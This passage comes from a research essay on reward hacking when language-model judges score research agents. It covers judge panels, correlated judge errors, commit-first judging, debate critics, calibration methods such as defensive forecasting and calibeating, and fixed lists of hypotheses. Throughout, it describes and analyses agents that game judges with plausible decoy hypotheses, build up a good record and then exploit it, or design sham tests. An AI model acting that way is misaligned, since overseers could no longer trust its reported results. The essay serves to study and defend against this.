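A developer can also combine the credences of several judges. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with reward models, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three judges give a rival credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.4, the lowest is 0.1, and the mean minus twice the variance is about 0.31. The last two methods are cautious because they give lower scores when the judges disagree more, so a rival that fools only one judge gets a low score.

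Newer versions refine the cautious estimate. *A Unifying Lens* replaces the single score with a distribution over possible scores and derives the discount from the distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) computes a lower confidence bound on the reward from the statistical error in the reward model's parameters and picks the answer with the highest bound.

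When a reward is weighted by credence, a cautious developer should work out the reward that each judge's credence implies and use the lowest reward, not the lowest credence. Under linear weighting, a lower credence always gives a lower reward. But a reward based on expected information gain peaks at a credence of 0.5, so lowering a credence from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the reward from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. (This is a derivation, not a published result.)

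Penalizing disagreement between judges can also hurt honest agents. Judges may disagree about a rival because it fooled one of them or because the question is open, and the reward is meant for open questions. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models correlated strongly with the quality of their attacker's answers (−0.70) but almost not at all with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05). A penalty for disagreement would catch some crude decoys and otherwise add noise to the reward.

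How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families on tasks where 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main task, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of extra judges like them could raise that above 2.6. One of the tasks is close to judging rival hypotheses, because the model must choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. There the panel was worth 2.5 votes and agreed with the human majority 88.7% of the time. The best single judge managed 91.2%.

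Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even ones from different companies, so the judges a developer would most want on a panel may be the least independent. Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and purpose-built decision models made many of the same errors.

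In the earlier example of keeping the best of 100 drafts, each draft deserved a credence of 0.02, but the winner scored 0.20 with one judge. If nine judges with fully independent errors averaged their log-odds, the winner would score about 0.05. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would score 0.10, and even an unlimited number of such judges would only lower that to 0.09. So a panel usefully cuts the overstatement by roughly half, but the winning draft still gets several times the credence it deserves.

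These calculations agree in direction with an experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), in which judges picked the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Panels of five judges overstated the winner's quality less than single judges did and chose slightly better answers. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean at choosing answers.

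Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge rates a rival at 0.4. The rival may deserve 0.4, or it may deserve 0.02 and every judge overrates it equally. Comparing the judges with one another can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs information from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) gets such information by checking a panel's riskier approvals of factual claims against sources.

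### When a model trains against its own approval

Most of these measurements use answers that nobody wrote to please the panel. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows what happens when a model is trained to produce answers that judges accept. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and graded them itself, without an answer key. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers it had accepted and less likely to produce the ones it had rejected. A separate check compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the grading nor the training used it.

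On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The new wrong answers were cleanly laid out and somewhat shorter than the old ones, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the inflation in the pass rate disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the inflation.

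Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

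The figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over the three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. In the run shown, all three families accepted 255 answers after training where they had not all accepted the model's earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

Zhou trained the model against the whole panel from the start, to keep it from specialising in one judge's weaknesses, and the share of wrong answers that got past all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that Zhou had kept out of the panel went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%, with no change in accuracy. After training against a single judge, this 14-billion-parameter judge had accepted only 77%, although Zhou measured the two results on different sets of problems. Training against three judges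 seems to have taught the model more general ways to get wrong answers accepted.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility s, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. If every qᵢ rises with s, and the judges have nothing else in common, then the chance that all of them accept a wrong answer is

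E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

The right-hand side is the value for independent judges. Suppose half of all decoys look weak and half look strong, and each judge accepts 20% of the weak-looking ones and 90% of the strong-looking ones. Each judge then accepts 55% overall. Three independent judges would all accept a decoy 17% of the time, but the three judges in this example do so 37% of the time, because all three are likely to accept the strong-looking decoys. If training teaches the agent to write only strong-looking decoys, the figure rises to 73%.

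Changing the voting rule doesn't help, because under any rule in which an extra vote in favour can't hurt, a decoy that looks more plausible is at least as likely to get through. A judge that responds to something other than plausibility would help. The model no longer applies if, for example, one of the judges has run the calculation or read the data.

### How far the result reaches

Zhou's paper also contains the best evidence for a sceptic. The first piece is a limit on how large the gap between the judge and the truth can be. Let a be the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting a leaves

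gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The gap can't exceed the model's error rate, because the judge can't rate the model as right more than 100% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, the gap can be at most 0.10. In the main experiment the error rate was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74, but Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer without reasoning at length. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge was slightly too strict, so there was no inflation.

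Chance also plays a part. With Gemma as both writer and judge, three of five training runs showed the inflation and two did not. A developer who tries a judge once and sees no gaming may have had a lucky run.

The objection that the low accuracy was artificial has some force, but it doesn't apply to all the evidence. Zhou found a gap of 0.28 in code that a small model wrote with its normal reasoning, before any training against the judge. Wang didn't suppress reasoning either, and approval rose while accuracy on new problems did not. But both used models far smaller than those a research agent would run on, and a stronger model would get most of these problems right.

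The limit offers little protection against inflated credence in rival hypotheses, though this is an inference, since Zhou did not study hypotheses. A mathematics model's task is to answer correctly, so as it improves, there is less room for inflation. For an agent writing rivals, the counterpart of accuracy is the share that are true, and a credence-weighted reward doesn't require them to be true. If 2% are true, the judge's average credence can exceed that share by as much as 0.98. A more capable agent need not write truer rivals, and may write falser ones if it has learned that those earn reward.

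### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to be careful doesn't help much. Zhou told a judge to work out the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge that could see an earlier score for the same text. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the earlier score's influence in the case tested.

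Commit-first judging requires the judge to write down its own answer before using the one it is judging, and to accept that one only if the two match. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2% with the same judge, even though the judge could see the other answer throughout. Under the same rule, a Llama judge that had barely been able to tell right answers from wrong ones accepted only 3.5% of the wrong ones. Hiding the answer until the judge had finished its own worked about equally well.

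It works because a judge whose answer doesn't depend on the candidate can match a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that was supposed to solve the problem first had a false-positive rate ten times higher, so its "own" solutions can't have been independent of the answer in front of it.

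The method also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem blind, and in three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89% on the same problems. Accuracy didn't improve much, but the model no longer learned to be convincing instead of correct. With Gemma as the writer and a small Qwen model as the blind judge, the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

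The method has two requirements that are hard to meet in research. First, the judge must be able to solve the problem. In Zhou's experiments with code, judges picked their favourite of 16 programs. Committing first reduced the gap between approval and test results from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Second, the problem must have an answer that can be matched exactly, such as a number. In a sense the judge supplies its own answer key, so commit-first judging works best on problems where an answer key would have been easiest to obtain.

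In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the first requirement with current models. A language model wrote Python functions in rounds of eight. Visible tests and a judge scored the functions, and the best two from each round served as examples for the next. A function counted as gamed if it scored highly but failed hidden tests. On a task about merging intervals, an ordinary judge let through 90 gamed functions out of 96 in one run and 93 in another. The judge had found the faulty line and praised it. With commit-first judging, there were no gamed functions in either run.

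On a second task, reading durations from text, gamed functions rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 under commit-first judging, because the judge had committed to a faulty solution of its own. In one run, the population of functions settled at exactly the judge's own score on the hidden tests. Selection now favoured functions that shared the judge's mistake rather than those that presented their own mistakes well.

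Gozel suggests an easy way to predict this by asking the judge to solve some tasks with known answers. The stronger judge solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Its success on the interval task under commit-first judging may therefore have been partly luck, since it committed to one solution per run and the recorded one was correct. A smaller and cheaper model solved the interval task every time and, as an ordinary judge, let through only 4 of 96 gamed functions. The experiment covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses judges.

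Hardly anyone uses the method yet. Gozel examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation packages and found it in none of the 24 set-ups where it could apply. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer already in view, the version Zhou found ineffective.

Shared training is another limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. A judge's error rate may therefore be much higher on the problems an agent gets wrong than in general, and the rate on those problems limits the false positives.

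### Committing to a forecast

A research question has no answer key, and two correct statements of a hypothesis can use entirely different words. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. The idea might still apply in modified form, but what follows is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

Before reading the agent's rivals, the judge could see the facts that need explaining, the favoured hypothesis and the plan of the experiment. It would then write its own list of rivals, with a credence for each, and forecast the result by assigning probabilities to a short list of possible outcomes. After that, it would read the agent's rivals and check whether each one is on its own list. If a rival is there, the reward would use the credence the judge has already written.

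This would remove some of the ways of producing decoys. A detailed mechanism and a few citations can't raise a credence that the judge fixed before reading them. Repeatedly rewording a rival doesn't help either, if the judge recognises every version as the same entry. The developer could also ask for a second credence after the judge has read the agent's text. If the second is usually higher than the first, and the extra confidence usually turns out to be unjustified, the agent's writing is making rivals seem more plausible than they are.

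The forecast is useful even when no rival matches. The expected information gain about the hypotheses can't exceed the uncertainty in the experiment's result, which is measured by the entropy of the forecast. If the judge is 95% sure that the dissections will turn up hardly any parasites, the limit is 0.29 bits, however plausible the agent makes the parasite hypothesis sound. The limit is loose for noisy experiments, whose results are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses. Matching is also easier, because the outcomes are a short list that the judge wrote.

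If rivals missing from the judge's list earn nothing, the agent learns to propose only what the judge would have thought of, dropping the most original rivals first. If the judge rates them after reading them, the agent can influence the credence again. Giving every unlisted rival a small fixed credence would be a compromise, but strawmen would earn it too.

Gozel's second task suggests that the agent would next learn which rivals the judge tends to list and overrate, and propose those. There are probably many such rivals for current judges. The models that Zhou used solved 93% of their problems, but even frontier models were much less reliable on the biological hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues gave them. A developer could run Gozel's check on settled research questions that are too recent for the judge to have read about, and use commit-first judging only in fields where the judge does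 well.

Committing first also doesn't give the judge any new information, so a judge that hasn't seen the subsample would still overrate the parasite. Agarwal and colleagues' later version of AutoDiscovery addresses this lack of information by showing the judge the earlier results, and a developer could extend it to show everything the agent has recorded. But a long project may leave far more material than a judge can read carefully, and the judge could easily miss the one result that matters.

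A critic could point it out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge, which stayed fixed during training, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on without a critic, but stayed reliable for much longer with one. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it was trained on the true answers.

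The critic would earn more the further it lowered the judge's credence in a rival, so it would have a reason to search the agent's records for evidence against each one. It would also have a reason to attack honest rivals. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's texts grew longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room for some arguments. If a critic won every time here, the judge's credence in every rival would be low, and even honest rivals would earn little. The critic can mention the subsample only if the developer lets it see the agent's data.

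## Second view: correct the judge with the results of the tests

A judge that has never seen the subsample will overrate the parasite however carefully it reasons, but the developer can correct the judge with the test result. The agent proposed the parasite so that an experiment could refute it, and the developer can record that refutation. Nearly every decoy that earns a reward is also refuted, so the exploit produces the data needed to remove it. The developer doesn't have to pay for labels or work out how the agent fooled the judge. Test results can also reveal a mistake that every member of a panel of judges shares, which the panel couldn't detect by itself.

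The simplest correction is to keep a record for each author. Suppose the judge treats its first credence of 0.4 as if it had already seen five rivals from this agent, two of them true. In the notation used for AutoDiscovery, that is Beta(2, 3). After k refutations in a row, the credence is

2 / (5 + k)

The sixth decoy gets a credence of 0.2 and the sixteenth gets 0.1. After 95 decoys the credence is down to 0.02, the agent's own credence in the parasite. Under linear weighting, those 95 decoys earn about 6 units in total, whereas a judge that stayed at 0.4 would have paid 38. The gap keeps widening, because the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of decoys. A thousand decoys would earn about 11 units instead of 400. (These sums, and the others below that have no named source, are worked illustrations.)

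| Payment rule | 95 decoys, judge fixed at 0.4 | 95 decoys, judge that updates on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | 38 | 6 |
| Expected information gain | 92 bits | 29 bits |
| Belief shift | 70 bits | 10 bits |

The correction works most slowly under expected information gain, because entropy falls more slowly than credence. A rival at 0.1 still earns 0.47 bits.

### Forecasts that cancel past errors

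The formula for the record assumes that the author behaves in much the same way throughout. An agent in training doesn't, and it may change its behaviour because the judge has changed. Defensive forecasting doesn't need this assumption. The forecaster only corrects its past mistakes and doesn't try to foresee anything. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed the method in *Defensive Forecasting* (2018, first released in 2005), and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) is a tutorial on it.

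Let q be the judge's credence in a rival, and let y be 1 if the rival passes its test and 0 if it fails. In its simplest form the method has three steps:

1. Add up the past errors, y − q, to get a running sum S. If S is positive, the credences have been too low. If it is negative, they have been too high.
2. If S is positive, announce a credence of 1, so that the next error can't be positive. If S is negative, announce 0, so that the next error can't be negative. If S is zero, either will do.
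3. When the result arrives, add the new error to S and start again.

The reason this works is visible in the square of the new sum:

(S + y − q)² = S² + 2S(y − q) + (y − q)²

Step 2 ensures that the middle term is never positive, and the last term is at most 1, so the square grows by at most 1 per round. After T rounds the sum is at most √T in size. The average error is then at most 1/√T, which is 0.1 after 100 rivals and 0.01 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of results, even one that an adversary picks after seeing each credence.

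This simple rule would still make a terrible judge because, as Perdomo and Recht point out, it amounts to predicting whatever happened last time. If an agent alternated between rivals it knows to be true and decoys, the judge would give every true rival a credence of 0 and every decoy 1, yet its average error would be almost zero. Under linear weighting, the agent would earn half a unit per rival, twice what it could earn from open questions with a well-informed judge.

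The remedy is to track errors separately for different levels of credence. For each credence q that it might announce, the judge computes

S(q) = Σ K(q, qₛ)(yₛ − qₛ)

where the sum runs over past rivals and the weight K(q, qₛ) is larger the closer the earlier credence qₛ was to q. The judge then announces a credence at which S(q) is zero, which it can find by binary search, or goes to 0 or 1 if no such credence exists. If rivals rated around 0.4 keep failing, S is negative around 0.4 and the judge has to move.

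Vovk and colleagues describe the same idea as a betting game. A sceptic bets against the forecaster's probabilities, with a stake that varies continuously with the forecast. The forecaster picks the probability at which the stake is zero, so the sceptic never makes money. One of their demonstrations used 1,000 fair coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros, a change much like that of an honest author who turns to decoys. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the change, while a running average would still have been about 0.25 at the end.

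The guarantee can be turned into a limit on what decoys earn, although this step is a derivation and not a published result. Under linear weighting, the payment for a rival is q(1 − y), which equals

q(1 − q) + q(q − y)

The first part is never more than 1/4. The second part is an error weighted by the credence, and the judge can keep the sum of these weighted errors small by tracking it along with the unweighted sum. If an agent submits T rivals, Perdomo and Recht's general bound then limits each sum to √(2T), so the agent can't earn more than T/4 + √(2T). For 1,000 rivals the limit is about 295 units, compared with 250 for an honest agent whose rivals all have even odds. An agent that submits only decoys can earn at most 45.

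### How well any judge can do

Most researchers in this field study a stricter target. For each credence v that the judge has used, let n(v) be the number of rivals that received it and m(v) the number of those that proved true. The full calibration error is

Σ |m(v) − v·n(v)|

with the sum taken over all the credences used. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can keep this error to the order of T^(2/3) against any adversary. Nobody improved on that exponent until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, reduced it by a tiny unspecified amount. They also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error below the order of T^0.54389.

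Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gave the first efficient algorithm that beats the old exponent, though its running time grows slightly faster than T^3.5. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, proved the first explicit bound, of order T^0.662942288. If constant factors are ignored, the new exponent lowers the bound for a million rivals from 10,000 to about 9,500, an improvement a developer would hardly notice. The lower limit is about 1,800.

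Full calibration treats 0.400 and 0.401 as unrelated credences, which is stricter than a reward needs. Smooth calibration lets errors at nearby credences offset one another, so its error can be much smaller. Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that an adversary can always force an error of order √T. Defensive forecasting already achieves this rate, so further work can improve only the constant, and no judge of this kind can bring its worst-case error to zero.

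Another advantage of smooth calibration is that the judge can achieve it without randomising, even if the agent knows the credence before it chooses its rival. Full calibration requires the judge to randomise and the agent not to know the credence in advance, but an agent that has trained against a judge for thousands of rounds may predict its credences well. Vovk and colleagues discuss the statistician Philip Dawid's example of an adversary that makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise. A forecaster that doesn't randomise can't be fully calibrated against this adversary. Defensive forecasts settle towards 0.5, where about half the events happen, and nobody who reads the forecasts to limited precision can find a fault in them.

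### A judge that distrusts everything

A calibrated judge can still be unable to tell which hypotheses will pass the test. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster announces 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first can tell which days will be rainy. A judge that has learned to distrust an author could behave like the second forecaster and give every rival the same low credence, so an honest rival would earn almost nothing.

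Suppose the agent stops proposing decoys after 95 refutations and then proposes only rivals with an even chance of being true. The judge that works from the record needs test results from 92 of these rivals before its credence recovers to 0.25, half the correct value.

Under linear weighting, the agent might never change. At a credence of 0.02, a decoy earns about 0.02 units and an open question earns 0.01 on average, because half the open questions turn out true and earn nothing. The judge has cut the reward for decoys by 95%, but it is still about twice the reward for open questions. A training method that compares rewards within a batch and rescales them would keep pushing the agent towards decoys. The low credence deters the agent only if training also takes into account that refutations reduce later rewards.

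A belief-shift reward doesn't have this problem. At the same credence of 0.02, a decoy earns an average of 0.14 bits, while an open question earns 2.8 bits because a confirmation would greatly shift the judge's belief. So a judge that learns from the record works much better with a belief-shift reward than with linear weighting. Under expected information gain, both rivals earn 0.14 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

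Foster and Hart have a better answer to blanket distrust. They measure forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, which splits into two parts:

Brier score = refinement + calibration error

Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. It is low when the forecaster sorts cases well, even if the probabilities are wrong. A forecaster who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry one has sorted the days perfectly, and changing those forecasts to 100% and 0% would correct them.

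Foster and Hart's procedure, calibeating, replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. They prove that this removes the calibration error in the long run without losing the sorting, even against an adversary.

Suppose an agent has submitted 50 decoys that the judge rated at 0.4 and 50 honest rivals that it rated at 0.6. All the decoys failed the test, and 30 of the honest rivals proved true. A judge that used only the agent's overall record would give its next rival a credence of about 0.3. Calibeating changes a rating of 0.4 to a credence of about 0 and leaves a rating of 0.6 unchanged.

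*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra error incurred while learning these corrections grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by the number of different forecasts, and that no method can do better. Rounding the judge's credences to tenths should therefore help. For true-or-false outcomes, the paper also gives the first method that achieves this rate and is itself calibrated. With several judges, the method can match the judge that sorts best, with additional error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of judges. A developer could use this to get more out of a panel, since the test results would show which members deserve attention.

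This correction doesn't help if the judge can't tell a decoy from an honest rival, as when one agent proposes the parasite as a decoy and another proposes it honestly. If the judge gives both proposals 0.4, the corrected credence will be too high for the decoy and too low for the honest rival, so the honest agent will lose part of its reward because of the other agent's record. Keeping separate records for the two agents would prevent this, unless one model writes both proposals.

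### What the judge keeps track of

Perdomo and Recht's guarantee covers only the features that the developer chooses to track. A judge might be calibrated overall because it overrates hypotheses about parasites and underrates hypotheses about pesticides by the same amount. An agent that discovers this can propose hypotheses about parasites until the judge's overall record shows the error, then look for another topic.

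The developer can ask for multicalibration, which means calibration on many groups of rivals at once, such as each topic, kind of evidence and length of text. Known methods achieve an error of order T^(2/3) multiplied by the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, leaving out smaller factors. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises this bound only 1.7-fold. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the exponent can't be improved in general, even with three groups, if membership may depend on the judge's own forecast. Calibration on groups is therefore strictly harder than plain calibration, but a developer can still use many groups.

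If every group starts with a clean record, a long list of groups lets an agent earn more by spreading out its decoys. With 95 decoys spread over 19 topics, five to a topic, it earns 28 units instead of 6. The judge could remove most of this gain by starting each new topic from the agent's overall record instead of from 0.4. But the developer still has to think of the groups. The ideal group would be rivals that the agent's unpublished pilot data already contradict, and a judge that can't see that data can't tell which rivals belong to it.

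An agent could also build up a good record and then exploit it. Suppose it submits 95 honest rivals, 38 of which prove true, so that the judge's credence stays at 0.4. If it then submits 95 decoys, it earns about 27 units from them, whereas another 95 honest rivals would have earned about 23. The gain is small and temporary, because the next 95 decoys earn only 16. Still, an agent near the end of a training run might find the switch worthwhile.

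*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies this kind of manipulation in repeated games. Many standard learning rules choose whichever action has done best on average so far. In some games, an opponent who knows this can shape the history of play and earn more in every round than it could by committing openly to one strategy. The opponent can't do so if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that for each action the learner took, no other action would have done noticeably better on the same occasions. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) shows that acting on suitably calibrated forecasts gives a learner this property. This suggests that a judge should correct each level of credence separately instead of relying on one long-run average for the author.

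### Late results and flawed tests

All these guarantees apply after many rounds, but the agent gains most from decoys at the start. In the example of the author's record, the first 16 of the 95 decoys bring in about half of the 6 units. These early gains matter little if the agent writes thousands of rivals during training, but they matter a great deal if each rival takes a month of laboratory work and the whole project can include only 20.

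Delay makes this worse. If the results of the 95 tests come back in batches of 19, the judge rates each batch without that batch's results, and the decoys earn 11 units instead of 6. If all the tests run in parallel, they earn the full 38. The developer can avoid much of this by holding back the rewards until a batch is complete, then correcting each rival's credence with the other results in the batch. Leaving out the rival's own result keeps an honest rival from losing credence merely because it failed. But holding back the rewards slows training.

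A more basic difficulty is that the judge learns how often the agent's rivals fail the agent's tests, which differs from how often they are false because even an honest test is sometimes wrong. If a test is right 80% of the time, 20% of decoys pass, so the judge's credence would settle near 0.2 and each decoy would still earn 0.16 units on average. A developer who knows the test's error rate can easily correct for this. The share of rivals that pass is 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the share that are true, so a pass rate of 20% implies that none of them are true.

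But the agent designs the test and could design a bad one. Suppose all its rivals are false, but it tests half of them so carelessly that they pass. The judge then settles at 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated on the recorded results. The agent earns 0.25 units per rival, as much as an honest agent with open questions, and has learned nothing about frogs. Comparing the judge with the recorded results can't reveal this, because the results themselves are false. The developer would have to repeat a random sample of the tests independently, which costs money, but the sample can be small if the penalty for a sham test is large.

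### AutoDiscovery with a memory

The closest experiment to this view is the follow-up to AutoDiscovery, in which Agarwal and colleagues let the judge learn from the search's earlier results. The correction uses what those tests found, not an author's success rate. After reading that the dissections found no parasites, the judge can lower its credence in the next hypothesis about parasites, but it learns little about a decoy on another subject.

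Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of supplying earlier results to the judge, GPT-5-mini. They counted a surprise whenever an experiment moved the judge's average belief by at least 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. Across five datasets, with 200 experiments per run, the original judge produced about 85 surprises per run. Showing it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses, with their results, removed about 32 of those surprises. Showing it the full history removed 28, and a commercial-style memory system that extracts and stores key facts removed 23 or 24. In runs of 800 experiments, the full history again did worse than the 25 most similar results and used more than eight times as much text. So a judge doesn't need all of an agent's records if a search can find the relevant ones.

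The figure of 37.5% spurious surprises is a net one. The earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because some of the evidence misled the judge. Correcting a judge this way is likely to make it worse on some rivals while improving it overall.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked experts in neuroscience and social science about 50 hypotheses in each field. For each hypothesis, the experts saw the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their outcomes, and they changed their beliefs in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses that the original system had counted as surprising, they agreed that the earlier evidence was informative for 29.5% in neuroscience (13 of 44) and 25% in social science (8 of 32), somewhat lower than the model's 37.5%. These results are only rough support because the samples are small and the appendix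 meant to describe the expert study is still blank.

The obvious next step was to reward the search only for surprises that remained after the judge had seen the earlier results. On its own, this change made almost no difference. The search explored different hypotheses but ended up with nearly the same number of lasting surprises. What helped was changing how the system chose hypotheses to test:

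- It skipped a hypothesis if the earlier results alone moved the judge's belief by more than 0.2, since the experiment would then probably add little.
- It preferred the candidate least similar to those it had already tested.
- It discarded near-duplicates before testing them, not after the run.

The new reward and these three changes together produced 30.6% more lasting surprises than the original search, or about 41 more in runs of 500 experiments. About half of the gain came from discarding duplicates. The search did about as well with the three changes and the old reward.

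This is weak evidence about decoys. The spurious rewards came from redundant hypotheses, which repeated or followed from something the system had already found, and nobody had written them to fool the judge. The new reward's failure also may not carry over to a trained agent. AutoDiscovery uses the reward to choose which branch of the search to extend, but then picks at random from hypotheses it has already written. In training, the reward would change what the agent writes, so correcting the reward could matter much more.

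The follow-up shows that a judge with a memory can withdraw a large share of undeserved rewards with modest drawbacks. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the memory may also discourage the system from returning to a question when stronger or conflicting evidence would justify it. If a careless first test has convinced the judge that the parasite is absent, the judge will give the parasite a low credence when an agent proposes it again with a better test. Under linear weighting or expected information gain, the agent would then receive little reward for checking.

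## Third view: have someone else write the rivals

On the third view, the problem is that the agent writes the rivals it benefits from refuting, and neither a better judge nor a longer record changes that. If someone else writes the rivals, the agent can't submit a decoy, however easy the judge is to fool. The developer also no longer needs a judge that can withstand thousands of rounds of training against it. An ordinary calibrated judge might be enough, because nobody with a stake in the result chooses what it sees.

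Research agents often propose hypotheses and also run the experiments that test them, as one agent does in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) prompts a language model working alone to attack its own hypothesis with "the strongest alternative you can construct" and to divide its belief among the candidates it considered. This prompt gives the model no reason to construct a weak alternative, but a reward for refuting the alternative would give it one.

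### A list that the agent can't edit

The simplest way to split the roles is to fix the list of hypotheses before training starts, as Kriz and colleagues did for Twenty Questions. Their list has 200 animals, all equally likely at the start of a game. The model in training, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, writes only the questions. GPT-5 supplies the probability of each answer (yes, no or maybe) for each animal, and the training program uses those probabilities to update how likely each animal is and to score each question.

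After training, the model identified 43.3% of the test animals within 20 questions. Although it was trained only on animals, it also did better than its untrained version on plants, celebrities and countries.

Kriz and colleagues compared this with the method from *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, in which the trained model also supplies the candidate answers and the probabilities of the replies. The fixed list did better on animals, plants and countries, and about equally well on celebrities. Part of the advantage came from training the model to reason before it asks. Without reasoning, the fixed list still improved play on animals, while the model that supplied its own candidates did no better than an untrained one. Kriz and colleagues attribute this failure to the small model's poor estimates. They weren't looking for decoys, so the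 comparison shows only that a model can be trained with a fixed list to ask good questions.

A fixed list also doesn't stop an agent from choosing which rival to attack. Suppose the developer, not the agent, lists the parasite as a rival. An agent that has seen the subsample can still propose the dissections and get far more credit for them than they deserve. This problem doesn't arise in Twenty Questions, because the questioner knows nothing about the animal except the answers on record. To prevent it in a laboratory, the developer would have to put the agent's data on the record too. The list still limits the damage, because the agent can refute each rival on it only once, whereas an agent that writes its own rivals can always add more.

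The agent can also exploit the model that supplies the probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the agent describes a test so convincingly that the model gives it a 95% chance of pointing to the right one. The agent's reward is then 0.71 bits, but if the test is right only 60% of the time, it provides only 0.03 bits of information on average. These figures, like those in the next part, are illustrative. Splitting the roles makes it harder to invent decoys, but the developer still needs someone to check the experiments.

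### Paying a second agent when its rivals survive

Someone has to write a fixed list of rivals, and a developer may not know enough about frogs to do it. In the competitive form of this view, a second agent writes the rivals and earns a reward when they survive the test. That agent has little reason to write a decoy, because it expects a decoy to fail.

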